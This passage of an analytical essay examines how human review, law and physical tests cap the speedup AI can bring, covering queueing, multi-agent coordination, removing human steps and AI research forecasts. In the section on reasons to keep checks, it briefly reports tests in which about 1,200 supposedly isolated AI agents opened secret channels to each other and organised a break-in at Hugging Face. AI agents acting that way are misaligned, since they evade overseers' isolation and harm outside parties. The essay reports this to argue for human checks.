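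For the same 20 percent and factor of ten, Amdahl's formula gave 3.6. The results are compatible because the 20 percent refers to different totals. A later commentary, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, points out that Gustafson measured the serial share on the parallel run, whereas Amdahl measured it on the original one. The 20 human days are only 2.4 percent of the original 820-day job, and with h at 2.4 percent Amdahl's formula also gives 8.2. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) reports that newspapers that year nevertheless suggested the Sandia team had disproved Amdahl's law.

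### A different human for each job

The reply works best when each job needs a different human. An AI tutor can teach a million children at once, because each child does their own learning. A child may still need most of a year to learn algebra, but the number who learn it grows with the number of instances, until there are no more children to teach. The same goes for patients who have to decide about their own operations and house buyers who have to read their own contracts.

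Human work grows here in proportion to the number of jobs, whereas Gustafson's start-up times stayed the same. No queue forms, because the supply of people grows at the same rate. But the supply doesn't keep up when the same person is involved in several processes. For example, a mother might have only one evening to read a tutor's report, a surgeon's letter and a mortgage offer.

### The same few humans for every job

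Many steps depend on a small group of people, such as the examiners at a patent office or the two engineers who understand a payment system. Adding AI instances then sends more work to the same people.

Suppose a reviewer can clear ten items a day on average. Queueing theory gives a simple result under these assumptions: items arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate; review times vary at random too, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution); and the reviewer takes items in order, does nothing else and never turns any away. The average time an item spends with the reviewer, waiting included, is then

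time in days = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

| Items arriving per day | Share of the time the reviewer is busy | Average days per item | Average number of items on the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 | 99 |
| 10 or more | 100% | grows without end | grows without end |

Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 increases the work by less than a fifth but makes the average item take four times as long, because the timing is uneven. A busy reviewer has few idle hours to catch up in, so a cluster of arrivals or a slow review delays the items behind it for longer. If all reviews took the same time, the average at 9.5 arrivals a day would drop from two days to about one. If items also arrived at even intervals, nothing would wait until arrivals passed ten a day.

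So an organisation can add AI instances for months and notice little, then face long delays after one more small increase. Several software companies have measured queues like this for code review. The delays are easier to fix than their length suggests. At 9.5 arrivals a day, a second reviewer working from the same queue cuts the average turnaround from two days to about an hour of working time. If AI instead prepares the files well enough for one reviewer to clear 20 a day, the average is slightly shorter still. But either remedy only raises the limit, and software can multiply its output much faster than an office can hire and train people.

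### Many attempts, one success

Sometimes only one attempt has to succeed. A company that wants to try out driverless buses may need permission from one town, and any town will do. Suppose a council takes 12 months on average to decide, always says yes, and is equally likely to decide in the next week however long the application has been waiting. If the company applies to n towns and the councils decide independently, the first permission arrives after about 12/n months, which is about five weeks with ten applications.

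Suppose the law also requires six months of public notice before any bus can run. Every town has the same notice period, so extra applications don't shorten it.

| Applications | Wait for the first yes (months) | Notice period (months) | Total (months) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 6 | 6.12 | 2.9 |
| no limit | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

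Amdahl's law applies here too, with the notice period as a human share of one third and the number of applications in place of k. Of the three cases, only this one gets a result sooner by running more jobs, and AI makes it much less work to prepare a hundred good applications.

The figure of 12/n is generous, though, because it depends on some councils deciding almost at once. If decisions came at random between month 9 and month 15, the average would still be 12 months, but with ten applications the first yes would come after about nine and a half. More applications could never bring it before month 9. The figure also depends on the attempts being independent. If every council waits for the same opinion from the national transport ministry, a hundred applications will get a yes little sooner than one.

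Attempts by copies of one AI model may not be independent either. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), summarising experiments by Anthropic, reports that agents based on the same model tend to make very similar key decisions. A thousand copies looking for a drug might test far fewer than a thousand different ideas.

### Liang's novelty bottleneck

The three cases treat the human step as a fixed piece of work. In Liang's model, from March 2026, human work grows with the task, which would undermine Gustafson's way round the ceiling. Let E be the number of small decisions in a task and ν the fraction of them that are novel. Besides specifying, checking and correcting, people have to divide the task into pieces that agents can handle. Total human effort is then

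H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

where the three c's are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work.

This formula does not include the number of agents. More agents get through the routine decisions sooner and then wait for a person to settle the novel ones. Liang also argues that novel work is serial by nature, since a researcher has to understand the last result before having the next idea. On this view, making an AI think a hundred times faster could shorten the chain of ideas in a way that running a hundred AIs at the old speed could not.

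The model makes five assumptions:

1. The decisions are roughly independent, and each takes a limited amount of explaining.
2. Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction stays constant.
3. Checking means inspecting the output, so more output takes more checking.
4. The person knows what they want and tells the AI.
5. The AI does not learn during the task.

In the model, doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort as long as any of the four terms in the bracket is above zero. If all four are zero, human effort doesn't grow with the task at all. The model has no intermediate case, such as human effort that grows with the square root of the task's size.

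Liang considers this the prediction most likely to be wrong, with good reason. One high-level instruction can settle hundreds of small decisions, so effort would then grow more slowly than the task. If an AI learned a person's preferences as it worked, the effort of specifying a task could grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Automatic tests and proof checkers already do some of the inspecting that people do under the third assumption.

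The jump also matters less in practice than it sounds. In one of Liang's simulations, a task of 5,000 decisions takes 5,250 units of human effort when the AI can infer none of the person's wishes, and 300 when it can infer 99 percent of them. Effort is proportional to the size of the task in both cases, but it falls by a factor of more than 17.

One of the supporting arguments is that the need for human checks falls only slowly as AI improves, but on Liang's own assumptions it falls very fast. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes only 37 percent of 100-step jobs without a mistake, so a person has to check its work at intervals. Liang assumes that the person checks often enough for each stretch of work to have at least an 80 percent chance of being free of errors. That means checking every two steps if the AI is right 90 percent of the time, every 22 steps at 99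 percent and every 223 at 99.9 percent. Liang says each of these improvements takes developers about the same amount of engineering work, yet each makes the interval between checks about ten times longer.

All of this comes from a model and simulations, not measurements. The simulations draw random numbers to decide which decisions are novel and which go wrong, then add up the human effort. Effort grows in proportion to the size of the task because Liang wrote that proportionality into the program. Liang acknowledges this, calling the result "essentially bookkeeping". The model could be tested by recording how much time people spend on AI-assisted projects of different sizes and checking whether the time per unit of work falls as the projects grow.

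### Can large teams of agents work together?

Even without human bottlenecks, a thousand agents may not do a thousand times the work of one. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up their colleagues' time, and the number of pairs who might have to talk to each other grows roughly with the square of the team's size, from 45 among ten people to 499,500 among a thousand.

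Liang applies it to people who each direct a set of agents. When everyone produces more, each person has more of the others' work to fit with their own. With Liang's illustrative numbers, agents that multiply each person's output by ten reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18, and the shortest possible project from 100 units of time to 55, a speedup of about 1.8. Different numbers would give a different speedup, but the general point seems right for teams whose members have to keep up with each other's work.

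Agents also have coordination problems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but struggle when they have to work as equals. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents had to reach a joint decision. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. Most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did much better than the other models, at about 85 percent, so the weakness may not last.

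*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work for different people and share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew. When the agents shared a budget, it helped to appoint a leader and state priorities clearly. For the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages worked better.

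In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam accepts that adding agents gets many problems solved faster. But he doubts that a team can solve much harder problems than one agent can, because in the experiments he has seen, the gains shrink very quickly as the team grows and may stop altogether. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing problems up could change his conclusion.

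The philosopher Toby Ord has quantified the loss. His analysis, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), finds that running ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times the computation. Much of the computation is wasted, but this adds little time once human steps limit the project's speed. If the same ratio held at every scale, a thousand agents would do the non-human part of the 100-day project 27 to 125 times faster, and the project would take 21 to 23 days. A perfectly efficient team would take just over 20.

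Recent reports suggest that coordination is improving quickly. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at Wharton, used to expect that people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as they build companies. He says in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that he was wrong, because AI systems can learn to organise the work themselves. The coding company Cursor had an older and a newer team of agents each build the database program SQLite from scratch. Lin (2026) reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the newer team coordinated better and reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. However, Cursor sells such agents and ran the test itself.

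Anthropic also had coordinated and independent agents search 15 open-source programs for security flaws. By Huxiu's account, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. The coordinated agents searched far more of the code, but in the parts that both groups searched, they used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, which is a reason to use both methods.

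The largest team with a detailed public description is the one in Martin (2026), *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had taken 11 days. The comparison favors the larger team, which had a newer model and started with 47 results that the earlier team had already proved. But Brooks's 499,500 pairs did not stop the larger team from finishing, because the helpers had little need to talk to one another. They took assignments from the lead and used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

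The task also suited a large team unusually well. It came as 60 separate statements, and a proof checker could accept or reject each proof, so none had to wait for a human reviewer. Work that a person has to judge doesn't have that advantage. Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, guesses in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and he wants governments to outlaw large swarms. Anthropic used software to monitor its thousand agents. One program checked every command before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

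## Second reply: taking humans out of the process

No person could have followed what Anthropic's thousand agents were doing, so software monitored them instead. People who expect very fast progress from AI think software will take over many other human steps too. Amdahl's formula treats the human share h as a constant, but they think h only describes how an organisation works today, with today's machines and rules. In their view, an organisation that removes its human steps also removes the limit they place on its speedup.

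### The last few percent

Suppose AI does everything it is given 50 times faster than before, and a company hands over more and more of the 100-day project.

| Human days left | Other days | Total days | Speedup | Projects a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 4.6 | 17 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 31 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 14 | 53 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 | 122 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50 | 182 |

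Each human day handed over to AI shortens the project by the same 0.98 days. That saving is a growing fraction of the time left, so the speedup rises faster with each day handed over. Handing over the first 15 human days raises the speedup from 4.6 to 14, and handing over the last five raises it to 50. With faster AI, even more of the gain comes from the last few days. If AI is 1,000 times faster, a single remaining human day limits the speedup to 91.

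Removing the last day of human work from a project makes little difference to a customer who wants only one project. It matters when each project builds on the result of the one before, as in research, because a year then has room for 182 rounds instead of 122. Removing that day also makes a company's past speedups a poor guide to its future ones.

But the last human steps may be last because they are hard to remove. In *Data-Driven Automation*, even when machines eventually take over every task, the human share of tasks shrinks only as a power of time. If it shrank in proportion to 1/t, for example, an economy where humans did 10 percent of tasks in year 10 would not reach 1 percent until year 100. That result applies to a whole economy, and a single company could get there much sooner.

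### How a human step disappears

The simplest way is for AI to learn the step. Software that transcribes a doctor's dictation removes the wait for a typist.

A machine check can also replace human judgement, as when a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, the software developer William Martin (2026) describes trying this with code review. He made it a rule not to read any of the code that AI writes for him. Automatic rules block the faults that AI code tends to have, and several different models review each change. One model sees only the change, another all the code and another only the specification, so that they are less likely to miss the same faults. Martin still decides what the software should do and tries it out as a user would. He expects the next bottleneck to be keeping those requirements accurate at this speed, so part of the human work has moved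 instead of disappearing. He doesn't report fault rates from before and after he stopped reading the code.

People can also keep the step but do it less often. A reviewer who can clear ten changes a day could read a random tenth of 90 changes, and the other 81 would not wait. A random tenth catches at most a tenth of the faults, but the company can use it to estimate how often the AI goes wrong and decide whether to check more. People can also merge several approvals into one. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, the blogger apenwarr (2026) offers a rule of thumb from decades in software: a bug fix takes half an hour to write, five hours with a colleague's review, a week if the architects must first approve a design, and a quarter of a year if another team has to schedule the work. Nearly all the extra time is waiting. If AI writes the fix in three minutes, it still takes about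 five hours with a colleague's review. The tenfold figure is an impression with no data behind it, but if it is even roughly right, merging two layers would save far more time than a better model could.

Finally, a company can switch to a process that never had the step. Automatic telephone exchanges, for example, connected calls without imitating the operator who plugged in the cables. The change can take a very long time. Mechanical switching dates from 1889, but the American telephone company AT&T needed most of a century to finish adopting it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* examines why adoption took so long.

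How well any of this works depends on why the step needed a person.

| Why the step needed a person | What can remove it | What resists |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacks the ability | Better AI, machine checks, sampling, a new process | Work that nobody can specify or test |
| Law or an authority requires a person | A new rule, or a process that the rule does not cover | Everything else, however good the AI |
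| The other party wants a person | A change of habit, or a much better or cheaper service without one | Customers who value the human for their own sake |
| The step happens inside a person | A process that does not need that person | Learning, healing and consenting |

People's preference for a human may be weaker than it looks. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch, which seems plausible for medical diagnosis but much less so for a funeral.

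The hardest human steps to remove are those that happen inside a person, such as learning. A company can sell a translation to someone who would otherwise have had to learn French, but someone who wants to speak French still has to learn it.

### Why AI may get a step that people do better

Companies can gain more by rearranging steps than by removing them one at a time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a row of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, which they call a chain, and the person then checks only the final result. If prompting and checking take t hours per attempt, and AI gets step i right with probability qᵢ, the person keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. On average the chain then costs

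t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

hours of the person's time. A longer chain needs no extra checking. It only fails more often.

Say an analyst has to fetch some data, clean it and draft a report, and that prompting AI and checking its work take an hour whether it does one step or all three. AI always succeeds at fetching and drafting but cleans the data correctly only 80 percent of the time, so cleaning with AI takes 1.25 hours on average. The analyst can clean the data by hand in one hour, which is faster for that step alone. But AI then has to stop before the cleaning and start again after it, with a check each time, so the whole job takes three hours, compared with an average of 1.25 if AI does all three steps. The analyst should clean the data by hand only if AI would get it right less than a third of the time.

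The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person five hours by hand or one hour to prompt AI and check its work. AI always gets the five easy steps right, but gets each of the five hard ones right only one time in ten. If easy and hard steps alternate, the person needs 30 hours. If the easy steps come together, AI can do them as one chain that takes an hour to prompt and check, and the person needs 26. Demirer and colleagues use this to explain why AI might help more with preparing a lecture than with tutoring, where the parts AI could do come between exchanges with the student.

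Now let AI get better at the five hard steps in the job where the easy ones come together. Choosing the best chains at each stage gives these figures:

| AI's success rate on each hard step | Person's hours | Speedup over 50 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 70% | 5.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 30 |
| 100% | 1 | 50 |

An improvement from 10 to 15 percent changes nothing, because the person still does the hard steps by hand, but an improvement from 70 to 90 percent triples the speedup. A company in this position could benefit little from several generations of AI and then a great deal from the next.

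The model probably recommends chains that are too long, because it assumes that the person always notices a failure and that checking takes the same time however much of the work AI did. A report based on the wrong data can read well, but an analyst who had fetched the data would have known about the mistake.

Demirer and colleagues also compared lists of the tasks in American occupations with records of what people use Anthropic's models for. AI tends to do steps that come next to each other, and it does fewer of the steps suited to it in jobs where those steps are scattered. It also does the same kind of step more often in occupations where it does the neighbouring steps. All three findings fit their model, but the evidence is indirect because a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

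### The last task in a job

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's O-ring idea to a single worker. The worker's output depends on multiplying the qualities of the individual tasks, so one task done badly spoils the whole. When machines take over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others.

Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a worker with ten tasks and ten hours. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the ten qualities. With one hour per task, output is 1. If machines take over five tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend two hours on each of the rest, and output rises to 2⁵, or 32. Even if the machines did their five tasks only half as well as the worker had, output would still be 1.

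In the model, a firm has one reason to keep a human on the last task and another to automate it. A worker with only one task left spends all ten hours on it, so output is 10, and a machine of quality 1 would bring it back down to 1. But automating that task also saves the worker's wage. Imas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm spends the money and still pays the worker, but if this is the only task left, it saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight. A reader's comment under the article concludes that such workers become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose their value.

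Which effect is stronger depends on whether more time improves the work. Spending ten hours instead of one may well improve a diagnosis or a bridge design, but not a signature on an expense claim. Approvals, which account for much of the waiting in many projects, therefore have little protection from automation in this model.

### Restrepo's bottlenecks

Restrepo studies the very long run. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include energy, logistics and science. He calls other work "supplementary" ("accessory" in an earlier draft) if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed. Crafts, hospitality and the work of judges may be supplementary.

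He assumes that AI will be able to do every task with some finite amount of computing, and that computing power will grow without limit. On these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, Baumol's cost disease would raise its price until even a very expensive machine was worth using. People may still do some supplementary work without machines, but this does not slow growth.

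Jones and Tonetti treat every task as a bottleneck. But in Restrepo's model, if humans permanently keep 3 percent of tasks, the effect depends on which tasks those are. This supports Bayesian Investor's point about dementia care and professional sport. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

His result has no dates, and his model, like most growth models, leaves out delays. The economy might keep growing even if the number of judges never changed, but a power station whose permit is before a court still has to wait for a judge.

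The effect on workers depends on how much computing power is available. If it is scarce, companies hand tasks over to AI gradually, starting with those that need the least computing. If it is plentiful, they hand over each task as soon as an algorithm can do it, and jobs and wages can change suddenly.

### Companies without people

All of this assumes companies that start with people and replace them. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, the working paper behind an October essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, add companies that consist of AI from the start. They separate competence, which is how well a worker does tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers do together as their number grows. In their numerical example, a group whose members have an average coordination score of y is most productive per member at a size of

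1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

That gives six members at a score of 0.75, 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99. At a score of 1 or higher, a bigger group is always more productive per member, and a single giant AI company can take over a large enough market.

People can keep competing with AI for a while by combining their strengths. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has an overall competence of only 1.8, because the weaker skill counts for more. So does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they score 5, so they can beat an AI that scores 4 at both.

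If the AI coordinates well, people don't keep their jobs for long. Suppose an AI copy costs as much as the lowest wage people will accept. Balanced teams of six people produce 13.8 units per person. When the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, teams of about eleven copies produce as much per copy, and companies staffed by people can no longer compete. All twelve coders and writers in the example lose their jobs at that point, although the AI is no better at coding or writing than before. In another version of the example, people and AI work in the same company, and the number of coders and writers falls smoothly to zero as the AI's skills improve.

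So a company could have good reasons for each of its human steps and still lose to a rival that never had those steps. Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from assumptions and are not forecasts, and current AI teams fall well short of such scores on many tasks. In a separate note, Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment.

### Reasons to keep the step

People introduced most checks because mistakes are expensive. Suppose 2 percent of a company's software changes contain a fault that costs $10,000, and a reviewer catches half of these faults. Each review then saves $100 on average. If better AI reduces the fault rate to 0.2 percent, a review saves only $10, while each hour of delay becomes more expensive because everything else has sped up. At some point the delay will cost more than the review saves, and the company should then drop the review.

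Rare disasters make human review more valuable. If one change in 100,000 also contains a fault that costs $100 million, and the reviewer would catch half of those faults, that adds an average of $500 to the value of each review. A bank may therefore need reviewers for its payment system long after a game studio has let its reviewers go. But nobody can measure a fault rate of one in 100,000 from a few months of experience.

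Machine checks can also fail together. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. The agents came to share false beliefs about how they would be graded, and organised a break-in by 700 of them at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. More agents of the same kind would have been poor supervisors. Human checkers have a milder version of this problem. Apenwarr notes that two inspections that each catch 90 percent of defects should let through only 1 percent, but that each team relaxes because it knows about the other. Dropping a second layer of approval may therefore reduce safety less than a company fears, although dropping the only layer may be more dangerous than it hopes.

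Checks have other uses. William Martin admits that reviewing code used to teach developers how it worked and keep them up to date on what their colleagues were building. When something goes wrong, customers and courts also want a person who can answer for it. Reviewers also need training. The paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, quoted in Import AI (2026), argues that governments should treat the training of human verifiers as a public good. Otherwise each company has a reason to automate the junior jobs in which future verifiers would learn to judge the work.

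But competition pushes companies to take humans out. In the 100-day project, a company that keeps five days of human work finishes in 6.9 days, while a rival that keeps none finishes in two. The rival could make three attempts and still finish first. A careful company can resist this pressure if its customers can see that its work is better, but customers often find out about poor checking only years later.

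### What the law requires

A legal duty binds the rivals too, at least within one country. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants and judging whether someone can repay a loan.

This is less of a bottleneck than it sounds. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, and supervision that runs alongside the work adds no time to it. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border work may be exempt.

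As of December 2026, these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 14 is in section 2, so it is delayed too. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit. The duties will apply to other high-risk systems in 2028. Older laws that reserve a decision for a doctor, a judge or a registrar still apply.

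This legal requirement moved easily, so such requirements may not be a fixed part of h. Legislators can also bring their dates forward or add new duties after an accident.

### The next slowest step

Some slow steps, as in Duraisamy's aviation example, do not depend on people. Suppose ten of the project's 80 non-human days go to a physical test that AI cannot speed up, such as one that requires cells to grow.

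| Human days left | Speedup without the test | Speedup with the ten-day test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 14 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 34 | 7.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 8.5 |

The speedup no longer rises steeply at the end. Removing the last human day now takes it from 7.8 to 8.5, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 10. The reply is therefore strongest for entirely digital work, such as mathematics and much of software, and weaker for drugs, aircraft and houses.

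Digital work still needs computers. In Restrepo's model, once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows exactly as fast as computing power. If machines take over research as well, output grows faster, at a fixed multiple of that rate, but it never explodes. Growth does explode in Jones and Tonetti's model, partly because extra output is used to build more machines, whereas Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given.

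Restrepo also roughly estimates the economy's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the computers, a gap of about 16 to 23 doublings. The comparison is crude, because AI already does many tasks with far less computing than a brain would use, but it suggests that computing power could limit how quickly AI replaces people across the economy, even after AI has learned to do everything they do. Computing power may limit AI research much sooner.

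The order in which a company tackles its bottlenecks therefore matters. In the project with the ten-day test, removing the last human approval would save one day, while a second incubator would save five days by letting the team run half of the test in parallel.

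## Forecasts and thought experiments about AI research

Nearly all AI research happens on computers, with no cells to grow and few permits to wait for. If removing people can make any field dozens of times faster, it is probably this one. A large speedup would also compound, because faster research produces better AI, which makes the next round of research faster. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help, recursive self-improvement. Jones and Tonetti's growth model has no separate feedback loop of this kind, so it can't be used to determine how strong the loop would be.

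People at AI companies still decide which experiments are worth running, judge the results and allocate computing power. Forecasters disagree about how long the companies will need people for this work, and about how much AI research can speed up in the meantime.

### The multipliers in AI 2027

A group of forecasters, including Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. It relies on an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster research on AI software goes with AI's help than with people alone. At a multiplier of 25, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in 25 weeks without AI. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more computers.

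The forecasters guessed how long each advance would take people working without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post by snewman from the same month, collects their median guesses. The last column below divides each human-only time by the AI speedup at the start of that step.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Time at that multiplier |
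|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years | 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 5 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

A superhuman coder can do any coding task that a company's best engineer can, and the company can use 5 percent of its computers to run 30 copies per engineer, each working 30 times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher. Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best person at every mental task. With AI speeding up the work, 117 years of human research would take 22 months, or less if AI's speed-up of research keeps rising during each step.

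The numbers get less reliable further down the table. The 95 years, for example, rest on a guess that the last gap is about one and a half times as hard to cross as the one before. As snewman points out, each guess builds on the ones before it, so the final date is much less certain than any single step.

The scenario was also faster than its own forecasters expected. Lifland put the chance of superintelligence by December 2027 at about 20 percent. His median date for human-level AI was 2031, though three years earlier it had been about 2060. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts actual AI research in November 2026 several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

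### Ten activities out of 200

Multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are possible only if AI can speed up almost all of the work. In snewman's thought experiment, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so progress can speed up by a factor of at most 100.

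The AI 2027 forecasters had already answered a simpler version of this objection. In their example, carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, so Amdahl's formula limits the overall speedup to a factor of 2. But if AI chooses better experiments, the team needs fewer of them. With a quarter as many, a 100-day project would need 12.5 days for experiments instead of 50, and the limit would rise to 8. This is a good point, because Amdahl's formula assumes that the team repeats the slow step as often as before. However, snewman doubts that good choices can make up for slowness in so many different activities, and expects AI to learn to choose experiments well only long after it can carry them out.

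Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that he reads each milestone as describing the AI's "weakest bottlenecking capability". On this reading, an AI that is no help with ten essential activities is not yet a superhuman AI researcher, however good it is at the other 190. According to the discussion under the post, such an AI would also run about 30 times faster than a person. Even if it were only as good as people at the ten hardest activities, and extra copies didn't help, it would finish them 30 times sooner, which raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000.

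In a follow-up, snewman accepted this reading and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would hold research back after each milestone. The highest multipliers still seemed implausible to snewman, who acknowledged that this might be a failure of intuition.

The reply makes the milestones much harder to reach, though. Greenblatt thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. That is a lot to achieve in 3.4 years of human work, and snewman wondered whether the forecasters had allowed too little time to reach the milestones. Until AI reaches that level, some activities will still need people, and Amdahl's law will fully apply.

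This limit also applies to the first milestone, because a superhuman coder only has to surpass people at engineering. Suppose people still choose the experiments and take as long as before to do so. Then a multiplier of 5 is possible only if choosing took at most a fifth of the original time, or if easier coding somehow makes up for the time spent waiting for people to choose.

Lifland, Greenblatt and snewman still disagreed about how unevenly AI improves. Lifland expected AI to master the various research skills at about the same time. A coding task that takes a person months is vague and offers few intermediate results that a machine can check, so an AI that can handle it should be able to handle other vague work too. But snewman suspected that making a new model involves far more than experiments and code, including collecting and cleaning data, building tests and simulated training environments,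 and bringing in experts from fields such as health care. Greenblatt thought such specialist knowledge hardly matters, because a capable enough AI could learn it quickly. A full list of the activities, with the time each takes, would narrow this disagreement more than further argument, but snewman could not find one.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

A thought experiment from 2025 compares three imaginary companies to explore how much slower AI research would be with fewer, slower and less able researchers. The H100 in the table is an AI chip made by Nvidia.

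| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

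AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose researchers are AI systems that think 50 times faster than people, so they fit 50 years of work into one calendar year. Their chips run no faster, so from the researchers' point of view, they have a fiftieth as many chips for 50 times as long.

The forecasters who devised the comparison guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by the same factor of 50 and staff by even more, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least about 10 times faster, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would get far less done than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would get only a little more done, has to explain why the two steps differ.

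Amdahl's law can explain why slowing researchers down affects a project more than speeding them up by the same factor. Suppose researchers' own work takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If the researchers become 50 times slower, the project takes 25.5 times as long. If they become 50 times faster, it finishes only 1.96 times sooner. The effect of slowing people down is a good guide to the effect of speeding them up only if labour and computing can replace each other fairly well, as they do when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1, so the thought experiment assumes part of what it is meant to support.

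Its defenders ask the sceptic to imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp would look as speculative to them as the step to AutomatedCorp looks to human researchers. The defenders argue that the two steps should have similar effects unless there is evidence that human speed is special. But researchers can look for that evidence in how they spend their own time. In the half-and-half example, the aliens would spend 98 percent of the project on their own work, so they would know that faster thinking could help them enormously, while human researchers would know that it could at most halve the project's length.

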